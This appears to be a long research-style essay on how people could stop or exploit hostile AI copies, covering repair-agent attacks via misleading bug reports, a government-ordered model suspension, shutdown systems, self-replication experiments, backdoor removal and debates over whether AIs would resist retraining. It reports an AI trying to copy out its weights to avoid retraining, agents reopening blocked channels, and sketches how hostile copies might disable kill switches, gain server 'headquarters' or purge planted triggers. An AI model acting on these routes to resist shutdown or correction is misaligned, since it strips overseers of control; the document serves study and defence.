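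EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the guarantees cover only 239 entry points into the libraries and inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of a computer with a RISC-V chip running Linux. Most servers use other chips. A week later, Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) reported a proof covering the complete run of one program on x86, which is far more common than RISC-V but harder to model.

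A program can also do the wrong thing without crashing, such as letting a stranger read someone else's files. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) uses the term logic bugs for such failures, where software breaks an unwritten rule about how it should behave. A proof that a program won't crash doesn't rule them out. Somebody has to write the rule down before anyone can prove that the software follows it, and Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that this step has become the bottleneck now that AI can do much of the proving. They work for a company that sells formal verification, but *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026), a researcher's blog post that is optimistic about the method, also warns that formally verified systems can still have bugs.

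No comparable proof covers the behaviour of a large AI model. One obstacle is that it is hard to state what to prove. "This program never crashes" is easy to express in a formal language, but "this model never lets a stranger's message divert it from its task" is much harder, because whether a message should change the task depends on its meaning, its sender and the circumstances.

Go shows that a precise statement wouldn't be enough. The rules determine exactly whether a player can save a group of stones, so one could formally state that KataGo's network judges every group correctly. But proving it would mean showing that millions of weights give the right answer in an astronomical number of positions. A proof about ordinary code can follow the steps the programmer wrote, each with its own purpose, but training leaves no such outline in the weights. The statement was also false. Someone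 could prove that the program around the network never crashes and calculates the network's output exactly as designed, but that wouldn't stop KataGo from losing its ring-shaped groups.

Hostile copies with enough time could therefore use proofs to block many attacks on the software around them. People would then have to focus on flaws in the copies' weights.

### Misleading the repairer

A repair agent reads a description of a flaw before fixing it, and an attacker may have written that description. In *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities*, Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote five misleading bug reports for each of 150 real repair tasks. Every report described a genuine bug but added a request, worded as routine maintenance, that would make the program less secure.

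In one example, a bug report for an astronomy program included a request for a small helper function. The agent fixed the bug and added the helper, which would run any command an attacker placed in a certain setting. The patch passed all the project's tests because they checked whether the program worked, not whether it contained anything extra.

The researchers gave all 750 reports to a repair agent running on each of three models. The patch both passed the tests and contained the planted weakness in 52.5 percent of cases with GPT-5-Mini, 54.0 percent with MiniMax-M2.5 and 48.5 percent with DeepSeek-R. The misleading additions hardly affected how often the agents fixed the real bug, so the fix rate wouldn't have revealed the attack.

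AI judges often missed harmful additions. Even with the report, the patch and automatic security scan results, they classified only 65.9 percent of cases correctly on average, and the best judge reached 75.8 percent. In a sample of 600 misses, the judge most often accepted the harmful addition as an ordinary fix or feature. In another 161, it looked for an open statement of bad intent and found none.

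The same reports tended to fool different models. If the three models had failed independently, about 103 of the reports would have succeeded against all of them, but 206 did. Part of the excess arises because an attack counted as a success only when the agent also fixed the real bug, and some bugs are easier to fix than others. Trad and colleagues then tried those 206 reports on a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and 85.4 percent succeeded. Because these reports had already fooled all three models, that figure is not Opus 4.5's general failure rate, but it shows that switching to a more capable repairer from another company can leave most of the problem in place. The researchers suggest that better models may be easier to fool because they follow instructions more faithfully.

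### When the repairers are copies of the attacked model

Hostile copies could refuse bug reports from people, but they would still have to examine the attacks on them. Suppose people had found a message that diverts the model from its task. A copy assigned to repair the damage would look through records of what the affected copies had read and come across the same message. The message might then divert the repairer too, unless the repairer's different instructions happened to protect it.

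If the flaw is a blind spot in judgement, an AI repairer that shares it might not notice it. KataGo stayed confident while it was losing its ring-shaped group of stones, and a second copy of the same network would have agreed with it. Copies could still learn from the outcome that something had gone wrong, as KataGo does when it loses the group, but it would be harder for them to work out which decision had caused the loss.

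Agents are also poor judges of their own repairs. In tests on nonpublic flaws by Heldt and colleagues, agents reported a complete repair in 12 cases with a known score, but 9 of those repairs did not get full marks. The researchers also compared a general instruction to review the repair with a more structured one, using a newer model, GPT-6 Sol, and the score was the same in 8 of 9 pairs.

The copies could give part of the work to programs that don't share the model's flaw. An ordinary program could replay an attack and record whether the software crashed, so no copy would have to read the attacker's text. A proof checker rejects a faulty proof even if the copy that wrote it judged it correct. Neither would help much if the copy had misidentified what needed protecting, because it would then run the wrong test or prove the wrong statement. Both also apply mainly to ordinary software. If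 the flaw is in the weights, something still has to judge whether the retrained model behaves properly, and the attack has put the copies' judgement in doubt.

People could gain more by fooling a repairer than by successfully attacking a single copy. If the repairer wrote a weakness into a patch, the copies' own update pipeline would install that weakness on every server. Testing the patch on a few servers first would catch a weakness that crashed them, but probably not one like the helper in the astronomy program, which does nothing until an attacker uses it.

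## Claude Fable 5: a reported flaw and 19 days offline

People fighting hostile AI copies might not need an exploit if they controlled the servers, because they could stop running the model. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after researchers at Amazon reported a jailbreak. The episode shows roughly how long it can take to stop, repair and restart a model, although these models weren't hostile.

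Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a few trusted organizations for defensive security work. The government's order came on 12 June, and Anthropic disabled both models for all users that evening. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new filter.

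### Switching the models off

The government used export controls, which restrict the technology that foreigners may receive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived, including the company's own employees. Anthropic cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as it later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Officials reportedly saw export controls as the fastest way to limit misuse while Anthropic dealt with the problem, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*. *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls this the first government intervention to suspend general access to a model.

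Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern time. The blogger Willison (2026) was running a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The script got its last reply just before 9:58 pm and an error message at 9:59 pm, 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived. Other users may have lost access earlier or later. The change took effect between two requests a minute apart, so Anthropic probably spent most of the delay reading the order, deciding how to comply and preparing the change.

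At 9:01 pm Willison could read Anthropic's public statement and still use Fable 5, so the announcement came at least 58 minutes before the cut-off on his account. This did no harm in June, but hostile copies that could read the news would have had about an hour's warning. People would need to stop such copies before announcing the shutdown.

Customers still had Anthropic's other models, and the error message recommended Claude Opus 4.8. People might hesitate much longer if they suspected all of a company's models, or if hospitals and power companies depended on the model they wanted to stop.

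Cutting off users also doesn't necessarily stop every copy. Anthropic kept the weights, and government researchers tested the new safeguards before the model returned, so at least a few copies were probably running during the suspension. If the model were hostile, even those test copies would need to run on isolated machines.

### A disputed flaw

Amazon's researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to CyberScoop, Amazon's report alarmed the administration.

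Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular program and fix any flaws in it. When the company tested other models on the same material, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws described in Amazon's report. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. If these results are correct, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from other models.

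Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. The comparison also covered only the flaws in Amazon's report, and the same technique, used on harder programs, might have produced answers that weaker models couldn't match. Anthropic maintained that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work. The Commerce Department, which had issued the order, includes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic said the center's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

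The White House AI adviser David Sacks called the jailbreak a safety issue and hoped that Anthropic would fix it so that Fable 5 could return. He also said that the company had refused to fix it before the government imposed the controls. On the day of the order, Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence. The company had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. It complied, but disagreed that such a finding justified withdrawing a model used by hundreds of millions of people. The disagreement hardly delayed the switch-off, because the order was binding, but it may well have delayed the model's return.

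### The new filter

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases. When a request is blocked, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. The classifier is only a workaround because, as Tom's Hardware pointed out, Fable 5 itself can still find the flaws in Amazon's report.

According to Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 can find the same flaws. Rerouting keeps attackers from using Fable 5's greater abilities, but it does little to limit what someone could learn about the flaws in the report.

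The filter is part of what Anthropic calls a safety margin. Anthropic's classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary still doesn't reach anything dangerous. Anthropic had given Fable 5 a wider margin than any earlier model. In the month before the release, it had also doubled the number of people working on these safeguards by moving staff from other teams. A wide margin can stop variations of an attack before anyone has tried them, whereas KataGo's patches gave little protection against untried variations. Fable 5 held up in the tests behind *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published four weeks after its return, but those tests didn't isolate the effect of the new filter.

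The filter caused more false alarms in ordinary coding and debugging. Users had already found the first release too restrictive, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. DeepLearning.AI's article reports that within days of the model's return, some users complained that it now refused basic biology questions as well. Anthropic promised to make the filter more precise over the following weeks. A developer in a hurry can install a crude filter first and refine it later, as long as users tolerate the false alarms in the meantime.

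### Where the 19 days went

Finding the flaw, switching the models off, building the filter and satisfying the government took very different amounts of time, and some of these steps overlapped.

| Step | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaw | release, 9 June | before the order, 12 June | at most about 3 days, if Amazon had no earlier access |
| Switching off | order arrives, 5:21 pm on 12 June | one user loses access, 9:59 pm | 4 hours 38 minutes |
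| Building the filter | unknown | by 30 June | probably 18 days or less |
| Satisfying the government | order, 12 June | controls lifted, 30 June | 18 days |
| Switching back on | controls lifted, 30 June | access returns, 1 July | 1 day |

Amazon's researchers may have started before the public release, because Anthropic had let several outside organizations test the safeguards in advance. Those organizations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours testing without finding a universal jailbreak. Amazon's finding is consistent with that result because it was a narrow way around the safeguards.

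Anthropic said it had moved quickly on the filter but did not say how many days its engineers spent on it. If they started after the order, the work took at most 18 days and could have taken only two. During the same period, Anthropic, Amazon and the government reviewed the evidence together, government researchers tested the new safeguards, and Anthropic negotiated with the Commerce Department. The 19 days are therefore poor evidence of how long such a repair takes.

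The filter may not have been the only thing delaying the return. On 26 June the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again, even though it has fewer safeguards than Fable 5. In a letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited significant progress in the talks and the company's commitment to work with the government on standards for security assessments. Commerce seems to have wanted an agreement on procedure as well as a repair. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the result as a fragile truce.

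Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms the day after the government lifted the controls. Customers who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services waited slightly longer.

Hostile copies that controlled their own updates could skip the wait for the government's approval, but they would still have to build the filter. If people controlled the servers, the 4 hours and 38 minutes would matter most, because people could take as long as they liked over everything that followed.

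### Reporting the next flaw

On 12 June Anthropic had to work out for itself which finding the government was worried about. It has since opened a programme for reporting possible hacking jailbreaks of Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform where researchers report security flaws. It is also setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to devastate a power grid, the company says it will begin temporary countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. It has promised to notify the government of significant findings and to share the new safeguards for independent testing.

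According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Even FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release, found that companies listened but disputed how serious its findings were, set their own timetables for repairs and did not promise to act.

A shared measure of severity might shorten such disputes. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported on 3 July that the company had published a draft scale. Anthropic proposed five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four points and adds up the scores:

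- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- Ease of weaponization depends on how much effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

The total sets a minimum level, which assessors may raise, for instance when no repair is likely soon. If the capability gain is zero, they stop there and rate the jailbreak CJS-0.

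Capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could find it, would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner now detects the flaw.

By this rule, Amazon's finding would probably also rate CJS-0, if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same. Anthropic wrote its draft just after a dispute over this point, so it isn't a neutral judge. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic helped to found, proposed its own scale. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compared it to CVSS, the standard system for scoring the severity of software flaws. The Forum's scale grades jailbreaks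 by the capability they give an attacker, their scope and how easy they are to deploy. All three resemble points in Anthropic's draft, though the two scales may weigh them differently.

Both scales are designed for cases where people misuse an obedient model. Suppose someone found an input that made every copy of a model stop working. The input would give an attacker no new hacking ability, so Anthropic's draft would probably rate it CJS-0, and a developer who repaired the most severe jailbreaks first might leave it for last. If people later had to fight that model, the unrepaired flaw would help them. Hostile copies would rank flaws by the threat to themselves, so they would put this one first.

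### Returning to an earlier version

A developer can also replace a faulty model with the previous version. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The company finished releasing an update on Friday 25 April, and users soon noticed that the model had become so flattering that it praised even bad ideas. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the instructions the model receives before every conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults.

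OpenAI had missed the problem before the release. Its automatic tests and a trial with a small share of users went well. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released it anyway. Noticing the fault and deciding to act therefore took longer than restoring the old version. A hostile model that behaved well in public might go unnoticed for far longer than a flattering one.

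Restoring an old version doesn't require anyone to understand what went wrong, so OpenAI could do it while still investigating the cause. This would help people only if the earlier version wasn't hostile too, and they might not know when the hostility began. Hostile copies with their own stored versions could also undo a bad update this way, but the old version would bring back its old flaws, including any for which people had kept an exploit.

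### Stopping a job within 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Control Room*, a post from November 2026, describes a much faster off switch for the models the company runs in its own research. The system tracks jobs such as training runs and tests, and stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the steps. Other AI models monitor the reasoning and actions of the model in training. When they find a problem, they raise an alarm or pause the job, depending on the risk. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it doesn't. The stop can take up to 35 seconds because the software temporarily stores permissions instead of checking them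 afresh for every request. OpenAI is trying to make it immediate.

If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until Control Room is working again. A hostile copy therefore couldn't keep itself running just by disabling Control Room. In June, by contrast, Fable 5 would have kept running if Anthropic's staff had been unable to act.

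The system covers all of OpenAI's research jobs on its most advanced models, and the company is extending it to other research. The models the public uses run on separate, more centralized systems with their own shutdown procedure, so the 35-second figure doesn't apply to switching off ChatGPT.

The 35 seconds also start only when a person or a monitoring program triggers the stop. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reported a much slower response a few weeks before OpenAI announced the system. OpenAI now trains its models without an internet connection and stops a job automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Automatic stops remove the delay while people decide, but they work only for problems the monitors can detect.

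### When the model resists

People controlled Fable 5 centrally, so they could withdraw it from every user in one evening without finding an exploit. The model's intelligence made no difference, because a copy can't produce output unless a server runs it. For hosted models, withdrawing access is a far better option for people than any of the attacks on Go programs or chatbots.

Neither Fable 5 nor GPT-4o tried to stay online, but a hostile model might act as soon as it expected a shutdown. Copies that worked on the company's own systems would have the best chance of interfering. They might change who had permission to order a shutdown, or alter the software so that it no longer checked with Control Room. Making the system refuse all requests when it fails would not stop a copy that could rewrite the part that does the refusing. People would have to keep that part on machines that no copy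 could change, and have a way to cut the power if it failed.

The switch also depends on people being willing to use it. Anthropic, a US company subject to US law, obeyed an order it thought was wrong. A government might be unable to compel a company abroad to do the same. And the switch would not shut down copies running on downloaded or stolen weights.

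## If the copies hold their own weights

If copies ran on computers they controlled, a company could not switch them off, and they could choose their own repairs. In May 2026 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, published a test of whether a model could copy itself onto such a computer without human help.

### Copying weights from machine to machine

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told AI agents to break into another computer, copy a model's weights and supporting software onto it, and start the model there. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests. The researchers made the targets easy to break into. Each had one simple weakness, no defences such as intrusion detection, and login details stored where a successful attacker would find them. The agents also received the target's address.

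Models with downloadable weights copied themselves. Claude and GPT agents copied a Chinese model, Qwen3.5-122B, instead, because their own weights stay on their companies' servers.

| Agent | Weights it copied | Runs without a refusal | Working copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | its own | 25 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | its own | 31 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | its own | 47 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 48 | 16 (33%) |
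| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 36 | 12 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 36 | 29 (81%) |

The rates leave out refusals, and Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of its 124 runs, though a hostile copy presumably wouldn't refuse. Success rates rose quickly. Claude Opus 4, released nine months before Opus 4.6, had succeeded in only 6 percent of runs.

The new copies could continue the process. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a rented machine in Canada and spread to the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction. The researchers then stopped it. A full chain was probably not typical. In separate tests of each step, Qwen3.5-122B made the first copy in 19 percent of attempts, the second in 9 percent and the third in 6 percent. At those rates, a single attempt at each step would complete the chain about once in a thousand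 tries. But a copy that fails can often try again, and each success adds another machine that can try.

Outside experts were less alarmed. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence said the agents had carried out fairly standard steps of a computer break-in. He also thought a model as powerful as Claude Mythos couldn't yet copy itself this way because it needs too much hardware. Moving a model's large files across a monitored network would also attract attention. Air and colleagues reply that companies running AI routinely move files of this size. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while companies take a median of 10 days to notice an intruder.

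The hardware objection seems the stronger of the two. Qwen3.5-122B needs two of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, and the smaller models need one chip of an older type. Few computers on the internet have such chips, and Air and colleagues expect the main bottleneck to be finding ones that are both reachable and poorly protected, a step they didn't test. They also measured only whether models can copy themselves when told to. The UK AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-copying in its own tests by late 2025.

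Spreading this way does not fix a shared flaw. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) points out that the copies are perfect, so no variation arises for natural selection to act on.

### Finding servers that people can't shut down

Copies might not need to break into computers one by one. In the appendix to his Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky describes how hostile AIs could establish a "headquarters" where they control the servers and people can't easily switch them off. They would need one because people who recognized the danger could attack or shut down the few sites that house most servers.

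The copies could recruit human allies through deception, threats or sincere promises of good treatment later. The allies would rent servers and buy property in their own names, so the authorities might see only an ordinary business. The copies could also stay on a company's servers and fake the signs of useful work. AIs that already operated military equipment might defend territory, or offer to help a government in exchange for protection.

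The site could be small, underground or split among several locations. Karnofsky compares the AIs' position to that of small countries that others hesitate to attack. Even if people kept the number of AIs low, an AI that broke into a few servers could earn money and rent more servers, since cloud companies don't require customers to appear in person. He offers this as speculation, to show that people shouldn't rely on any one way of stopping the AIs.

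How well the copies could repair the flaw would depend on which of these routes they took. On servers rented by allies, they would control the whole update pipeline. Copies hiding on a company's servers would have trouble disguising a large training run, and the company could overwrite their weights without knowing they were hostile. AIs scattered through the rest of the economy would be even worse off, because they would depend on the people around them to install any patch.

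### Five responses to an attack

If copies that controlled their own servers noticed an attack, they could respond in five main ways. The times below are rough estimates that draw on the records of chatbots, KataGo and the self-copying experiment.

| Response | Computing power and data | Time | What the copies must test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter inputs | little computing power, a few recorded attacks | hours to days | whether variants get through and ordinary messages don't |
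| Isolate affected copies | almost none, but a reliable sign of which copies are affected | seconds to minutes after detection | whether the rest can work without them |
| Switch to another model | storage and chips for a second set of weights | minutes if already installed, up to an hour or so per machine if not | whether the other model has the same flaw or different aims |
| Diversify by fine-tuning | a training run and separate data for each variant | days or more, preferably before an attack | whether the variants really fail on different inputs |
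| Retrain | many examples of the attack, and anything from one chip to a large cluster | hours to months | the old attack, new variants and every ordinary ability |

Copies that filter their messages could reduce false alarms by letting the filter learn from each new attack. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* suggests that detecting exploitation and learning to resist it during use may be easier than making a system robust beforehand. It adds that this gives attackers some influence over what the system learns. People could exploit that by sending fake attacks that resemble the copies' own urgent messages, so that the filter learns to block both.

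When the copies isolate another copy, they lose its work, even if it was healthy and they isolated it by mistake. Agents may also find another way to communicate. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, staff closed an unsanctioned channel between the company's agents on 5 and 6 July 2026, and the agents had another by 8 July.

If the copies switch to another model, it might not share their hostility toward people, a problem that a company switching models wouldn't have. A model from a different developer could refuse the copies' orders or report them to people. An earlier version of their own model would be more likely to share their aims, but also more likely to share the flaw. The copies could limit the danger by giving an outside model only narrow jobs, such as checking messages, but the flawed model would still be in charge of everything else.

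Diversifying keeps the copies' own model but gives groups of them different further training. How much this helps depends on how well an exploit transfers between variants. Suppose there are *k* equally large groups, and an exploit built for one of them works on a share *t* of the copies in each of the others. The exploit then affects this share of the whole population:

1/k + (1 − 1/k)t

With ten groups and *t* at 90 percent, the exploit still reaches 91 percent of the copies. If *t* is 3 percent, roughly the rate at which the first cyclic attack beat Go programs other than KataGo, it reaches about 13 percent. But those programs had trained separately from scratch. For groups that started from the same weights and had only a little extra training, *t* would probably be much closer to 90 percent. At that rate, even a thousand groups would leave 90 percent of the copies exposed.

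If the copies diversified more thoroughly, they would lose much of what makes them effective as a group. Identical copies can predict one another's decisions and use the same patch, whereas ten variants might need ten patches, each tested separately. The variants would also have less reason to trust each other, since training that changes how a variant fails may also change its goals.

### The price of retraining

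Retraining can take surprisingly little computing power. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, removed planted triggers from models with up to 8 billion weights in 20 training steps. Each step used 1,024 passages of 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the whole process took about 84 million tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training needs six arithmetic operations per weight per token:

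6 × (8 × 10^9) × (8.4 × 10^7) ≈ 4 × 10^18 operations

One H100 could do that in about three hours at typical efficiency. A model with a trillion weights would take about 350 chip-hours. OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 took 2,000 times as many hours, so for large models the search for remaining flaws could take far more computing time than the retraining. Bouger and colleagues also knew which trigger they were removing. Copies that had seen only the effects of an attack would first have to work out what caused them.

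Making a program more robust can also make it less capable, as happened to KataGo after nine rounds of hardening. FAR.AI gives an example from image recognition, where one of the best defences of 2022 scored 84 percent on ordinary pictures, a level undefended programs had reached four years earlier. Hostile copies might accept such a loss for a few days, but they would be doing worse work while people were attacking them.

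### Whether retraining removes a planted trigger

Planted triggers allow a clean test of retraining, because researchers know exactly what they put into the model and can check whether the trigger still works afterwards. In the best-known early experiments, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) studied "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) summarize this work as showing that the hidden behaviour could survive ordinary fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and adversarial training. Adversarial training might even teach a model to recognize its trigger better.

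Later work has confirmed that triggers can survive training meant for other purposes. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted triggers during the first phase of training, then put the models through three clean stages of the kind used to turn a language model into an agent. They gave each model 32 attempts at every prompt containing the trigger. Their largest model, with 4 billion weights, produced the planted behaviour at least once on 92.0 percent of those prompts after the first stage, 91.3 percent after the second and 92.7 percent after the third.

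The same trigger worked more often in larger models, ending at a success rate of 13.1 percent in a model with 0.6 billion weights and 51.9 percent in one with 1.7 billion. These models are tiny by current standards, and it is unclear whether the trend continues in larger ones. A rarer kind of trigger worked on only 10.5 percent of prompts in the largest model. Neither kind lowered the models' scores on ordinary tests, so copies that tested only their general abilities would have found nothing wrong.

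Training aimed at triggers does better, even when the defender doesn't know which trigger to remove. Bouger and colleagues planted eight triggers in each of several models, then trained the models to ignore one at a time, which often disabled others too. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing a trigger that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French. But two triggers that made the model print a fixed sentence kept working almost every time unless the researchers targeted that class of trigger. Further training on clean text alone had no effect on any of the triggers.

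Huang and colleagues turned this into a defence. A defender who suspects an unknown trigger plants a second, known one and then trains the model to ignore it. In 115 experiments on an 8-billion-weight model, planting the second trigger alone erased the first in about 56 percent of cases. After the defender had also removed the second, the original worked less than 5 percent of the time in 35 of the 40 cases examined in detail. Triggers planted together, up to four at a time, were harder to erase at the first step, which succeeded about 36 percent of the time. Traces of the original trigger remained in the model's internal activity even when its behaviour had returned to normal.

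So a trigger that developers planted for emergencies might well survive if hostile copies retrained themselves for some other reason. Copies that suspected a trigger would have a promising way to remove it, but they would struggle to confirm that it was gone because they wouldn't know what to test. Huang's triggers were added in late fine-tuning, so the same defence might work less well on triggers planted as early as Hu's.

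Flaws that nobody planted may behave differently. A planted trigger links one narrow kind of input to one behaviour. KataGo's mistake came from a faulty way of judging whole groups of stones. Retraining stopped particular attacks, but variations still worked.

### Reasons an AI might refuse to retrain

Retraining has another possible drawback for a model with aims of its own, because the retrained version might not share them. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Salib (2024) argues that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reasons not to. Salib uses words such as "want" as shorthand for how an AI acts, so the argument doesn't require AIs to have feelings.

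Training shapes a model's aims only indirectly. Suppose developers reward an AI for making paper clips, but it learns to value bending metal, which usually earned the reward. The AI then trains a better successor with the same reward. The successor discovers that casting clips is faster and learns to value casting. The successor is better by the developers' measure, but it will use metal that the first AI wants to bend. The first AI could prevent this only by finding its real aims among its billions of weights and transferring them to the successor, which nobody knows how to do.

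*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) attributes the older idea that agents protect their aims to the researcher Stephen Omohundro, who argued that a goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent's future self shares it. Earlier mathematical work had supported this for an agent that always chooses the best action. The 2020 paper found that when agents choose imperfectly, their alignment with the original goal can deteriorate exponentially as they modify themselves. Copies under repeated attack might have to retrain many times, so even small changes in their aims could compound.

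Copying avoids part of the problem because no training takes place. But Salib notes that if an AI's aim refers to itself, as in "maximize the metal that *I* bend", an exact copy becomes a competitor.

The argument is weaker for repairs than for improvements. A much more capable successor has to find new strategies, and new strategies can bring new aims. A repair might change how a model handles one kind of message and leave most of its behaviour alone. The copies could also retrain just one copy, watch it closely and keep the old weights in case it went wrong. This wouldn't guarantee safety, since the retrained copy might hide a change in its aims from the others, just as a hostile model might hide its aims from people.

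*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to pessimists about AI, suggests that human-level AIs would at first need to align only a slightly more capable successor. They could use the methods that people had used on them, or invent better tools for reading a model's internal workings. That might be easier for an AI than for a person if the AI and its successor "think" in a similar way. But hostile copies would be evidence that the human methods had failed at least once.

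An AI might also not care whether its aims survive. *Scheming AIs* (2023) considers a model that likes paper clips but would happily work for a later version that likes staples, because the later version would still be "me". The paper finds no obvious reason to expect such a specific attitude.

*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the opposite prediction to Salib's. It accepts that today's AIs don't understand their own weights well enough to rework them, but expects that later ones will, and that they will fix whatever they regard as flaws. A copy with almost any aim would regard a weakness that lets people disable it as a flaw, because it couldn't pursue that aim once disabled.

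Salib accepts that his argument fails if an AI doesn't recognize the danger, or if it has already learned to align its successors. He thinks AIs will most likely learn to recognize the danger first, to improve themselves second and to align their successors last, so they would wait to improve themselves. Copies losing a war would be less able to wait, since they might lose everything they were trying to protect if they did nothing.

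There is little direct evidence on whether copies would hesitate to change their own weights. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus, after training on documents that said it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests, tried to copy its weights out in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent in the control condition. The model was resisting a change that other people were making for their own purposes, so the result is weak evidence about how it would treat a repair it controlled itself. If copies did hesitate, they would probably rely on filters and isolation for longer, which would help people who had prepared variations on their first exploit.

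### Could a model repair itself until nothing worked?

In 2023 FAR.AI suggested that an exploitable AI might improve itself until it was no longer exploitable. FAR.AI was discussing a well-intentioned AI, for which this would be good news. A hostile AI with the same ability would gradually remove people's ways of attacking it.

In 2023, FAR.AI put the chance that robustness would be solved before transformative AI arrives at 20 percent, the chance that it would be solved afterwards at 45 percent, and the chance that it would never be solved at 35 percent. If it is still unsolved when transformative AI arrives, these forecasts imply a 56 percent chance (45 out of 80) of an eventual solution. These guesses predate the much better defended chatbots of 2026. They also concern what the whole world might achieve and don't estimate how long it would take, whereas hostile copies might need a solution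 within days.

FAR.AI argues that a solution could come late, because advanced AI would make research cheaper and give people far more to lose from attacks. It compares the problem to codes, nearly all of which were broken for centuries. A US standard from 1975 was broken in 1999, but the standard adopted in 2001 has not been broken so far. Robustness might likewise have a solution that is hard to find and then very hard to break.

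FAR.AI's argument that AI systems may always be vulnerable to attack is that progress in machine learning has helped attackers as well as defenders. Human intelligence hasn't made people immune to manipulation either, as cults show. FAR.AI thought it plausible that the systems of 2040 would resist the attacks of 2020 but fall to new ones. In that case, the copies could keep repairing themselves indefinitely, and the outcome would depend on whether people found new exploits faster than the copies fixed them.

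### The private copy that people keep

The best way for people to counter self-repair is to test exploits on a copy of the weights saved before the model turned hostile, which they can do without limit and without the hostile AIs noticing. They would have to store that copy somewhere safe in advance, because hostile AIs inside the developer's network might delete or alter any weights kept there.

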